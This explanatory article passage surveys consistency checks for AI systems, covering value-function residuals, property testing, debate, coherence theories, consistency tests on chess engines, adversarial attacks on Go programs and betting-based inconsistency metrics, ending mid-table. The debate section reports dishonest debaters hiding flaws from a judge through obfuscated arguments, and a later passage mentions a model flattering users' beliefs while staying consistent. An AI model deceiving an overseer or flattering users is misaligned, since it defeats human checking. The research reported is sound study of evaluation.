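Fujimoto and colleagues measured how inaccurate a value function with low residuals can be in reinforcement learning. They trained value functions for a fixed policy (a fixed way of choosing actions) in five simulated robot tasks, then ran the policy to find the true values. They compared minimising the squared residual with training towards fixed targets, using data from either the policy itself or noisier versions of it that sometimes acted at random.

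In a task with a running robot, using the noisiest data, the method that minimised residuals reached an average squared residual of 0.09, compared with 144 for the method with fixed targets. But the values from minimising residuals were off by 50% of the average true value, compared with 25% for fixed targets. Fixed targets gave more accurate values in all five tasks at every noise level.

Fujimoto and his co-authors identify two causes. One is that errors can cancel. If every value is too high by 1 and γ is 0.99, each residual is only 0.01. If each value is instead off by 1 in a random direction, the residuals average about 1 in absolute value. Something similar can happen in a question tree. A model that overstates every count by 20% would find 30 primes below 100, 18 below 50 and 12 between 50 and 100, and the two smaller counts would still add up to the larger one.

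The other cause is missing data. The paper's simplest example has two states and no rewards, so both true values are zero. The data include the step from the first state to the second, but nothing about what follows. A program can therefore assign the first state any value and still have zero residual, provided it makes the second state's value slightly higher to allow for discounting. Similarly, a model could claim there are 40 primes below 100, with 25 below 50 and 15 above, and pass unless someone also checks the 25 or the 15.

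The residual was more useful when the data came from the policy itself. In that case, lower residuals were associated with lower errors among value functions trained by the same method. This suggests that a falling residual can be a sign of progress within one training run, at least if the checks cover the questions on which the top answer depends. A lower residual is much weaker evidence that one model is more accurate than another trained differently.

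### When a few random checks are enough

In some special cases, a small sample of local checks does guarantee something about the whole. Property testing, a field of computer science, studies when this happens. According to the lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), such tests work well when any large departure from the property causes widespread local violations.

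The best-known example is a test for linear functions by Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*. Take a function f that turns a string of 100 bits into a single bit. It is linear if

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

for every pair of strings, where addition works digit by digit and 1 + 1 = 0. Each linear function has its own set of positions in the string. It outputs 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. There are about 10³⁰ possible inputs, so nobody can check them all. The test picks x and y at random, runs the function on x, y and x + y, and checks whether the equation holds.

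If a random check passes with probability 1 − ε, then f agrees with some linear function on at least 1 − ε of all inputs. O'Donnell (2012) gives a short proof in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*. Each linear function's score is the share of inputs where it agrees with f minus the share where it disagrees. Fourier analysis shows that the squares of these scores add up to 1 and their cubes add up to 1 − 2ε. The sum of the cubes is at most the highest score times the sum of the squares, so the highest score is at least 1 − 2ε. The linear function with that score therefore agrees with f on at least 1 − ε of the inputs.

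This result doesn't depend on the length of the strings. If f differs from every linear function on more than 1% of inputs, each random check has more than a 1% chance of failing, so at least one of 300 checks will fail about 95% of the time.

Computing f(y) + f(x + y) for a random y can correct the remaining errors. Both y and x + y are random inputs, so if f is wrong on 1% of inputs, this sum gives the right value for x at least 98% of the time, even if f(x) itself is wrong. Repeating the procedure and taking a majority vote makes an error very unlikely. Program checking, which Blum proposed, similarly tests a program's output on one input by running the same program on related inputs.

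A function can pass the test and still give wrong answers. If someone changes a linear function's output for a single input, a small number of random checks will almost certainly miss it. The test also doesn't show which linear function f resembles. A program that uses the wrong set of positions is still linear, so it passes every time. To tell whether f resembles the right function, a tester needs some correct answers from another source. One hundred are enough, one for each string that contains a single 1, because they determine a linear function's values on all 10³⁰ inputs.

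Other properties need more checks. A function is monotone if changing a 0 to a 1 in the input never lowers the output. The usual test picks a random input and a random position in it, then compares the outputs with a 0 and a 1 in that position. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* shows that the number of checks must grow with the length of the input, though it remains tiny compared with the number of possible inputs.

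Ordinary question trees lack the structure that makes the linearity test work. In that test, each input appears in a huge number of checks, one for every string the tester could pair it with. An answer in a question tree appears in only two checks, one that compares it with its own sub-answers and one that uses it to check the answer above. A model can therefore make a false answer at the top look consistent by changing one sub-answer to match, then one of that answer's sub-answers, and so on down to a base question. At depth 30, this takes about 30 false answers and fails only one of more than a billion checks.

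Computer scientists can rewrite a formal proof so that a checker who reads only a few bits of it will probably notice if it is wrong. The linearity test is one component of this method. But a question such as which transit system a city should build has no formal proof to rewrite. Splitting the question in several ways adds checks, but no theorem guarantees that an answer which passes them all is correct.

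### Flaws that nobody can locate

If random checks are unlikely to find a flaw, an opponent who knows where it is could point to it. This is the idea behind debate, where two models argue before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) explain it with prime numbers in *AI safety via debate*. Alice states how many primes there are in a large range and how many are in each half. If the total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false, and Bob picks a false one. Alice then splits that half and Bob picks again, until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. For a range of about a billion numbers, this takes 30 rounds, whereas checking every number would take a billion tests.

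Bob has to know which half is false. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions, in which dishonest debaters could often keep their opponents from knowing this. Barnes and Christiano call the problem obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which few steps of the argument are false. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being false.

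Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of smaller primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because it has none below some number X and none above X. At least one of those last two claims must be false. But an honest debater who could always tell which was false could factor the number by repeating the process, and factoring it is extremely hard. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, since the honest debater could explain why factoring is so difficult. They found less obvious examples in all the physics questions they studied, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string.

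An honest argument can look much like a dishonest one to the judge. It may also be long, with many steps that must all be correct. Barnes and Christiano began writing out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 steps before it was half finished. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in a dishonest one, so the judge can tell them apart only by checking enough steps to find a false one.

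Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. The argument must be either short enough to search or robust enough that a few false steps wouldn't make its conclusion wrong. They think many important decisions can't be justified by either kind. Theorists have since designed debate rules that avoid the problem under formal assumptions, though researchers disagree about how much this helps with ordinary arguments.

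The problem also affects amplification, which has no opponent looking for flaws. One hidden mistake in a long decomposition can spoil a correct direct answer, as mistaking 91 for a prime did in the earlier example. A person who saw the two answers disagree would know something was wrong but might have no practical way to find out what.

### Does agreement make answers more likely to be true?

Philosophers have long argued over a similar question about beliefs. According to coherence theories of justification, people are justified in holding a belief if it fits well with their other beliefs. Coherence usually means that the beliefs support one another as well as avoiding contradictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two traditional objections. The isolation objection is that a set of beliefs can be coherent without any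 contact with the world, just as the events in a good novel can be. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent set of beliefs, there could be others that are just as coherent but contradict it.

In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis defended a limited role for coherence with an example about witnesses. If several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because they would be unlikely to tell the same false story by chance.

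This effect can be strong. Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects. Each witness names the culprit 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. If one witness names John, the probability that John is guilty rises from 1% to 10%. If a second witness independently names John, it rises to 55%, and a third brings it to 93%.

Lewis thought each witness must start with at least a little credibility. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that enough agreement between independent witnesses would establish the truth even if each report on its own were worth nothing. Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson later proved that this can't happen if "independent" and "worth nothing" have their usual meanings in probability theory.

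A witness's report that John is guilty is worthless on its own if the witness is equally likely to make it whether or not John is guilty. If two such reports are also independent given whether John is guilty, the probability that both witnesses name him is the product of the separate probabilities. That product is the same whether he is guilty or innocent, so hearing both reports leaves the probability of his guilt unchanged. In the example, witnesses who always name a suspect at random leave that probability at 1%, however many of them agree.

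In 1994, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield raised a different objection to coherence, arguing that making a set of beliefs more coherent can make it less likely to be entirely true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a bird called Tweety. Someone hears from one source that Tweety is a bird and from another that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly until a third source says that Tweety is a penguin. The set is now more coherent, but all three claims can't be more likely to be true together than the first two. *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (Merricks 1995) defends coherence theories but accepts that Klein and Warfield proved that added coherence can make a set of beliefs less likely to be entirely true.

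Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that the calculation leaves out the evidence. A third source independently saying "penguin" is a reason to believe the other two. Once the calculation includes what the sources said, the larger set can be more probable than the smaller one. Similarly, a tree with 2,000 answers is less likely to be right in every detail than its top answer is to be right alone, but sub-answers from reasonably reliable and separate sources can still make the top answer more believable.

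Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of claims is more likely to be true, even when the sources are independent, somewhat credible and equally reliable for both sets. For some pairs of sets, which one is more probable depends on how reliable the sources are, so any fixed ranking by coherence is wrong at some level of reliability. Olsson proved a similar result for two witnesses who make the same claim. These results are a reason to doubt that any consistency score could rank AI models by accuracy without other information about how reliable they are.

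Defenders of coherence have several replies. Staffan Angere used computer simulations to show that, for almost all the measures of coherence philosophers have proposed, the more coherent set is usually more probable. Huemer came to think that his own proof used the wrong definition of independence. Olsson, who remains a critic, agrees that incoherence is often a good reason for people to reconsider their beliefs.

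In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston (2021) accepts the theorem but rejects the lesson that critics draw from it. He argues that noticing that reports agree can change how much each one is worth as evidence. In his example, he saw a strange shadow in his two-year-old son's bedroom at night. A day later his son said something like "snake" while playing, and a few days after that his six-year-old daughter said "Oh, it's a snake". None of these events meant anything to him at the time, since the children often pretended to see animals. Together they made him search the room, and he found a snake.

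The example with 100 suspects shows how this is possible. Suppose there is a 1% chance that both witnesses are truthful. Otherwise both are dishonest, and each names an innocent person at random. If one of them names John, the probability that he is guilty stays at 1%, so a single report is uninformative. But if both name John, the probability rises to 50%, because two liars would rarely pick the same name. The theorem doesn't apply here because the witnesses' honesty is linked, so each report is evidence about the other.

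Now suppose that dishonest witnesses agree beforehand on which innocent person to blame. Witnesses will then name the same person whether or not they are honest, so their agreement is not evidence against John, and the probability of his guilt stays at 1%. A language model's answers are often closer to this case. They all depend on the same weights and training data, so one misconception can affect the answers to both a question and its sub-questions. A model that tells people what they already believe could be just as consistent as one that works out the truth. How strongly agreement supports an answer therefore depends on how likely the model's answers would be to agree if they were wrong.

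## What did consistency checks find in superhuman chess engines?

Chess engines are programs that evaluate positions and choose moves, and the strongest consistently beat the best human players. Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, which rises when a player beats strong opponents. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) puts Stockfish 17, a leading engine, at about 3,000 Elo when it looks only 20 half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one side). Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked human, was rated 2,839 in September 2025.

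Anyone can see who wins a game, so it is easy to show that an engine plays well overall, but it is much harder to check a single evaluation in the middle of a game. If an engine rates a position as slightly better for Black and a grandmaster disagrees, the engine is probably right, but nobody can play out every continuation to confirm it. However, the rules of chess imply many relations between positions that even a novice can verify.

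Fluri and colleagues chose chess because it is one of the few subjects in which superhuman models already exist. They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that, like AlphaGo Zero, combines a neural network with search. Leela gives each position an evaluation between −1 and 1, where 1 means the player to move will win, 0 means a draw, and −1 means the player to move will lose.

### Two Bellman checks and two symmetry checks

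The forced-move check uses positions with only one legal move, such as when the king is in check and has one square to escape to. Playing that move can't change who is winning, so the evaluation should be the same before and after it. The recommended-move check extends this to positions with several legal moves, where the evaluation should stay about the same after the engine plays the move it rates as best.

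Question trees only resemble the Bellman equation, but these two checks test the equation itself. Chess gives no reward until the game ends and has no discounting, and the next position belongs to the opponent, whose gain is the player's loss. The equation therefore becomes

V(s) = the largest value, over the legal moves, of −V(s′).

The engine's recommended move should have the largest value of any legal move. If only one move is legal, its value is the only one to consider. Suppose Leela evaluates a position at 0.3 for White, then at −0.1 for Black after White plays the recommended move. The second evaluation equals 0.1 for White, so the residual is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

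The other two checks use symmetry, which is like asking the same question in different words. In a position without pawns or castling, directions on the board don't matter, so rotating or reflecting the board should leave the evaluation unchanged. Pawns move in only one direction, which rules out this board-transformation check for most real positions. Position mirroring, which works for any position, swaps White's and Black's set-ups and passes the turn to the other player.

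The recommended-move check is a little less strict than the others. Leela's evaluations estimate an uncertain result, and the uncertainty shrinks as the game goes on, so even a good engine's evaluation will change slightly from one move to the next. Fluri and his co-authors do not count these small changes as failures.

### Rare but large errors

For three of the checks, the researchers took 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. The board transformation check needed positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 random positions with eight pieces, the same four for each side. Leela searched 400 nodes (roughly, positions examined) for each evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play.

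| Check | Differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 0% |

Large violations were rare on every check, but 0.2% of 400,000 positions is still about 800. In about 120 positions, the recommended move changed the evaluation by more than 0.5, so the evaluation before or after the move must be off by more than 0.25.

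The rates for different checks are not directly comparable. For board transformations, the researchers recorded the largest difference across seven transformed versions of each position, which makes a large gap more likely than a single comparison would. The rate for forced moves is probably low because the searches before and after the move examine mostly the same positions. When there is only one legal move, Leela spends its whole search on what follows that move.

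Rotating or mirroring a position changed the current player's estimated chance of winning by as much as 69 percentage points. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended Re8, which moves a rook to e8. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%, because Re8 was a mistake that allowed White to checkmate.

Black may not have been losing already, because another move might have kept the advantage, and the Bellman equation uses the best move available. Lowering the first evaluation from 68% to 0% would satisfy the check but might replace one error with another. To correct the evaluation, Leela would have to compare Black's other moves again.

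### How violations fall with more search

Fluri and his colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search.

| Nodes searched | Differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 0.06% | Under 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | Under 0.01% |

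With a single node, Leela uses the neural network's evaluation without further search, and one evaluation in nine shifted by more than 0.25 after the recommended move. Searching 100 nodes removed most of these large violations. Progress was slower after that. Increasing search eightfold, from 400 nodes to 3,200, reduced violations by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

Each doubling of search removes roughly the same share of the remaining failures. If this trend continued, eliminating 90% of the differences above 0.25 would take about 12 times as much search, and eliminating 90% of those above 0.05 would take about 80 times as much.

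Random sampling becomes a poor way to find failures as they become rarer, so the researchers tried a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. It started with 1,000 random positions without pawns and measured how much Leela's evaluation changed when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It selected positions with large changes, swapped pieces between them, and made small random alterations, such as moving a piece to another square. It repeated this for up to 20 generations, then started again with new positions. The method requires only Leela's evaluations, not access to its neural network.

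The researchers ran the genetic algorithm three times and compared it with random sampling. Each run examined 50,000 positions, with Leela searching 1,600 nodes.

| Difference in evaluation | Random sampling | Genetic algorithm, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5% to 8.9% |
| More than 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% to 3.8% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9% to 1.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
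| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08% to 0.2% |

The first run found nine times as many differences above 0.75 as random sampling did. The second found even more, including one above 1, which random sampling never produced. But the algorithm found no more differences above 0.1 than random sampling, and far fewer above 0.05. The algorithm searches for the largest violations, so it is useful for finding an engine's worst errors but can't show how common errors are.

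### Stronger engines are not always more consistent

The researchers ran the same four checks on Stockfish 15.1, which uses a different search method from Leela's. Stockfish 15.1 can evaluate positions with either a neural network or an older formula that human experts designed. To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted the amount of search until each setup scored about half the points against Leela in at least 1,000 games. Stockfish needed about 81,000 nodes to match Leela with the neural network and about 4.1 million with the older formula. The researchers also tested the older formula with only 81,000 nodes.

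The table shows how often evaluations differed by more than 0.25.

| Check | Leela, 400 nodes | Stockfish, neural network, 81,000 nodes | Stockfish, older formula, 4.1 million nodes | Stockfish, older formula, 81,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended moves | 0.2% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Forced moves | 0.05% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Board transformations | 0.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |
| Position mirroring | 0.01% | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |

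Leela looks far more consistent than Stockfish, but part of the gap comes from how the two engines score positions. Leela gives a score of 1 or −1 only when it finds a forced checkmate, whereas Stockfish scores a win as certain once its confidence is high enough. This makes the differences between Stockfish's evaluations larger.

The Stockfish versions share a scale, so their results can be compared directly. At equal playing strength, the older formula was more consistent than the neural network on all four checks. The extra search it needed to reach that strength seems to be the main reason, because the advantage mostly disappeared when it had only 81,000 nodes. With that little search, the older formula would lose a large majority of games to the neural-network version, yet it was still slightly more consistent on recommended moves and mirroring, so ranking the engines by those two checks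 would put the weaker one first.

### Faults or unfinished searches?

Metamorphic testing, an older method from software engineering, compares a program's outputs on related inputs. In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues (2023) applied it to Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions. They checked whether evaluations stayed consistent when a position was reflected, when the colours were swapped, and after the best move was played. They also replaced a piece with a stronger one, which should never make that player's position worse. Stockfish violated every relation to some extent, and Méndez and colleagues concluded that their tool could identify issues in the best available engine.

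Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, doubted that these were real faults. The original study had limited Stockfish to a depth of 10 half-moves (five by each side). The four titled players they interviewed, including two grandmasters, all said this was too shallow for any purpose. One said serious preparation needs a depth of at least 30, and another said a good computer could reach that in seconds. Many of the original positions were also randomly generated or came from chess problems.

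An exact repeat of the original experiment gave nearly the same results. For colour swaps, about 10% of positions failed even the loosest test, which allowed evaluations to differ by up to the value of one pawn. Deeper search did not reduce violations on the original positions, contrary to expectations. Colour-swap violations became more common at greater depths, by an average of 6.9 percentage points across the thresholds tested.

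Deeper search did help on realistic positions. The researchers searched 21,000 positions from games on Lichess, a chess website, to a depth of 20. Reflecting the board from left to right produced violations in 3.4% of cases on average across the thresholds, and almost none above 0.3 of a pawn. They also let Stockfish search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes with no depth limit. In each case, it reached a depth beyond which the violations disappeared.

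Before that point, a violation can appear at one search depth and disappear at the next. In a position from one of Carlsen's games, Stockfish at depth 20 gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns. With the colours swapped, it gave Black an advantage of 2.17 pawns, which is usually enough to win. At depths 19 and 21, the two evaluations agreed closely enough to pass a moderately strict test, and from depth 25 onwards they always did.

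Martin and colleagues traced much of the problem to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. That order depends on where the pieces stand, so reflecting the board changes it. Stockfish also saves time by skipping lines of play that can't beat the best one found so far. If it starts with a different move, it may skip different lines and reach a different evaluation.

To test this explanation, they altered Stockfish so that it considered matching moves in the same order on both boards. At depth 10, this change eliminated about 95% of the differences in random positions and about two-thirds of those in Lichess positions. At depth 20, it eliminated no more than 10% in either set, though it reduced about half of them to less than 0.4 of a pawn. In many of the largest remaining cases, Stockfish had found a forced checkmate on one board and missed it on the other.

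They call this behaviour a feature rather than a bug. Early in a search, Stockfish has little information about which move to try first, so it tries moves in an arbitrary order. Making the order the same on both boards would slow the program down without improving its play.

This settles whether Stockfish's developers need to fix anything, but the evaluations can still be wrong. When two mirror-image positions get different scores at depth 10, at least one score is inaccurate, whatever the cause. A user who sees the difference learns that the search has not converged. Deeper searches could still give both positions the same wrong score, because they use the same method for each.

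The replication's objection to random positions applies to Leela's board-transformation check, but the other three checks used positions from real games. Martin and colleagues found the effect of move order in a kind of search that Leela doesn't use, so their explanation may not apply to it. In both studies, more search generally made evaluations of realistic positions more consistent.

Martin and colleagues suggest that such tests may be more useful for less conventional chess programs, including those built on transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses rotations and colour swaps to test language models that evaluate chess positions. Rotating the board changes the text that a language model receives, so the test can show whether the model's evaluation depends on the position or on how it is written.

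### Attacks on Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a rule that Go players would recognise. Adding a stone where it can't affect the outcome, usually inside territory one player already controls, should not change the evaluation or the best move.

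The attack on KataGo, the strongest of the four Go programs in the study, used 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. The algorithm added one or two meaningless stones to positions from each game and looked for large errors. When KataGo ran without search, every game had an altered position where its estimated chance of winning was wrong by at least 50 percentage points. With 50 steps of search, this happened in 58% of the games, and KataGo chose a losing move in 68%. A game counts toward these figures if even one altered position causes the error, and each game offered about 600,000 of them on average, so the errors may still be rare.

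The researchers used KataGo itself, with 800 steps of search, to judge whether the added stones were meaningless. They also showed 100 examples to three amateur players, who quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. The amateurs recognised every bad move made without search, but only 70% of those made with search. For questions beyond any available expert, a tester might not have a stronger model to use as a judge.

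A much weaker player can sometimes recognise a strong program's mistakes. Lan and colleagues also studied NoGo, a related game in which capturing stones is forbidden. Their neural network won all 1,000 games against a traditional program, but in 10 of 20 test games, the attack found mistakes that the weaker program could identify. As in chess, the stronger program was not always more consistent. KataGo won more than 99% of games against Leela Zero, another Go program, and its choice of moves was harder to disrupt, but its evaluations were easier to disrupt.

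Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo by playing whole games against it. They trained an opponent to exploit its weaknesses, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The opponent won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, which is more than KataGo needs to outplay the best humans. Even with 10 million steps per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

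Amateurs could beat the opponent at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the opponent's strategy by studying its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of these games, often until one move before it lost the ring. Those estimates agreed with each other, so checks on consecutive positions would have passed for most of the game. A check around the loss of the ring could have failed, but a tester who sampled positions from ordinary games would be unlikely to find such a position.

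Symmetry checks might not have helped either. By default, KataGo averages its move predictions over rotations and reflections of the board, which makes the predictions agree across orientations. But a ring of stones remains a ring when the board is rotated or reflected, so averaging can't correct an error that KataGo makes in every orientation.

The result of the game, which doesn't depend on KataGo's estimates, revealed the problem. Some positions that KataGo rated at 99% may still have been winning with perfect play, but the estimates were badly wrong as forecasts of how KataGo itself would do. A consistency check, by contrast, can identify a particular pair of conflicting evaluations.

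KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by including ring positions in its training. This stopped the original attack, but Wang and colleagues retrained their opponent and won 47% of games against an updated version using 4,096 steps of search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- **More training on ring positions.** A retrained attacker beat KataGo's May 2024 version in 56% of games, even with 65,536 steps of search.
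- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 steps of search but only 4% at 4,096. The attacker from the final round won 42% at 65,536.
- **A different type of neural network.** They replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker at 65,536 steps.

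Each defence made attacks harder, but most of the successful new attacks still used rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this weakness comes from self-play, in which a program trains against itself. An opponent with the same blind spots is unlikely to steer the game towards them. Every training game ended with a true winner, but those results could correct KataGo's judgement only in the kinds of positions its games reached.

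## How is inconsistency between probabilities measured?

Two evaluations of the same chess position should be equal, so the difference between them measures the inconsistency. Probabilities for different events can conflict in more complicated ways, and comparing these conflicts requires a common unit. Many researchers use money, treating a forecaster's probabilities as prices for bets and calculating how much a trader could win without risk.

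Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. The forecaster would then consider 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader sells the forecaster one of each for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the trader hands back $1 and keeps 20 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers and economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If the two probabilities added up to less than 100%, the trader would buy both tickets instead.

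Stated probabilities are coherent if they fit at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes. In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite list of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against it. If the probabilities fit a distribution, every bet priced at those probabilities breaks even on average under that distribution, so no set of these bets can win in every outcome. More surprisingly, whenever the probabilities fit no distribution, some set of bets wins in every outcome.

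Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if no Dutch book exists against a set of answers, no further test of those same answers could show them to be incoherent.

### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a score. Suppose a model states probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for n events. List the possible outcomes in enough detail to settle every event, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. A trader stakes bᵢ on event i, using a negative stake to bet against it. The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee:

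the maximum over b of the minimum over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

Without the limit on total stakes, the trader could double the profit by doubling every bet. Maximising the profit within that limit is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve without knowing which events will happen.

In one of their examples, a model forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. Asked in separate sessions, the model gave these probabilities:

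- 0.4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0
- 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1
- 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1

The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. The trader buys one-third of a ticket on each narrow range, sells one-third of a ticket on the wide one, and is left with 0.0334/3, or 0.01113. The trader keeps this amount wherever the return lands. If it lands in the wide range, the payout from one narrow ticket covers what the trader owes on the wide one. If it lands outside, no ticket pays out.

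The score can also be interpreted without bets, as the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent forecast, where "distance" means the largest change to any single probability. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.01113 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them add up, and no smaller change would. An ideal forecaster's probabilities are coherent, so at least one of the model's three answers must differ from the ideal by 0.01113 or more. This bound is the minimum error of R/(k + 1) given earlier for a sum of k parts, and the linear program extends it to any set of related events.

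The minimax theorem of game theory explains why profit and distance are equal. If the trader chooses the bets and an opponent chooses a probability distribution over outcomes, the theorem implies that the trader's best guaranteed average profit is the same whoever chooses first. When the opponent goes first, the trader does best by putting the whole stake on the event whose stated probability is furthest from its probability under the opponent's distribution, and the average profit is exactly that difference. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that makes the largest difference as small as possible, which is the nearest coherent forecast. The distance is above zero whenever no distribution matches the stated probabilities, so this argument also proves the harder half of de Finetti's theorem.

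Adding a question can raise the score but never lower it, so models can be compared fairly only if they answer the same questions. Rounding probabilities to four decimal places has very little effect, since it can create a profit of at most 0.00005.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defends treating a language model's answers as one forecaster's prices, even when the model answers each question in a new session with no memory of the others. It argues that although separate prompts give separate estimates, the estimated quantities belong to the same set of possible worlds. A trader can also bet in as many conversations as they like. Andrews suggests giving the model the same role throughout a batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree.

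A model can have a good reason to answer differently in different contexts. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, imagines training text by two authors with different styles, one asserting a claim and the other denying it. A model that predicts this text perfectly might give the claim a 70% chance in the first author's style and 30% in the second's, since style is evidence of who is writing. But the style of a user's question isn't evidence about the claim. If the model's probabilities were prices for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, a trader could buy the ticket for 30 cents in the second style and sell it for 70 cents in the first. Dragonevskiy concludes that more data or larger models won't remove this kind of inconsistency, because training to predict text never compares the two answers.

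### Equal gaps that are not equally bad

Suppose one forecaster gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation, and another gives 89% and 1%. Both totals miss 100% by 10 points, and the linear program gives both a score of 0.05. But the second forecaster's answers are more seriously inconsistent. The 89% implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, while the forecaster's direct estimate is 1%. An insurer covering that risk would charge 11 times as much based on the 11% as on the 1%. The first forecaster's figures for the negation, 50% and 60%, would lead to fairly similar prices.

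Paleka and colleagues designed their arbitrage metric to reflect this difference. They imagine a trader dealing with a market maker whose prices change with each trade, which also stops the trader from repeating a winning bet without limit. Moving an event's price from p to p′ gives the trader a profit of log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't, where log is the natural logarithm. The violation is the largest total profit the trader can guarantee by moving prices.

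For an event A and its negation, the trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, choosing p so that the profit is the same whether or not A happens. Solving for p gives a violation of

−2 log(√(F(A) · (1 − F(not A))) + √((1 − F(A)) · F(not A))),

where F is the model's forecast. For 50% and 60%, the best p is about 0.449 and the guaranteed profit is 0.010. For 89% and 1%, the best p is about 0.966 and the profit is 0.057, more than five times as much. A model that gives 100% to both an event and its negation has an infinite violation.

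Paleka and colleagues have similar formulas for paraphrases and for one of the rules on conditional probabilities, where the market maker cancels a bet if its condition isn't met. They compute the other violations numerically. Since they measure every violation as a profit in the same unit, they can add the results of different checks. Fluri and colleagues had used a separate measure for each kind of check, which made such totals hard to interpret.

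### Allowing for noise

A forecaster who gives a candidate a 48% chance in one run and 50% in the next is strictly speaking inconsistent, but not badly confused. Paleka and colleagues' second measure, the frequentist metric, compares a violation with the random error a reasonable forecaster might make.

They imagine a forecaster with a perfect simulator of the world, who runs it 400 times for each question and reports how often the event happens. The reported figure has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/400), where p is the true probability. This is 2.5 percentage points for an event with a 50% chance, but only 0.5 points for one with a 1% chance. For a negation, the violation is

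|F(A) + F(not A) − 1| / √(F(A)(1 − F(A)) + F(not A)(1 − F(not A)) + 0.001),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. A check fails if the result is above 0.129. This corresponds to 2.58 standard deviations, which the imaginary forecaster would exceed only about 1% of the time.

The table applies all three measures to four pairs of forecasts.

| Forecasts for A and not A | Linear program | Arbitrage metric | Frequentist metric |
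|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 51% | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
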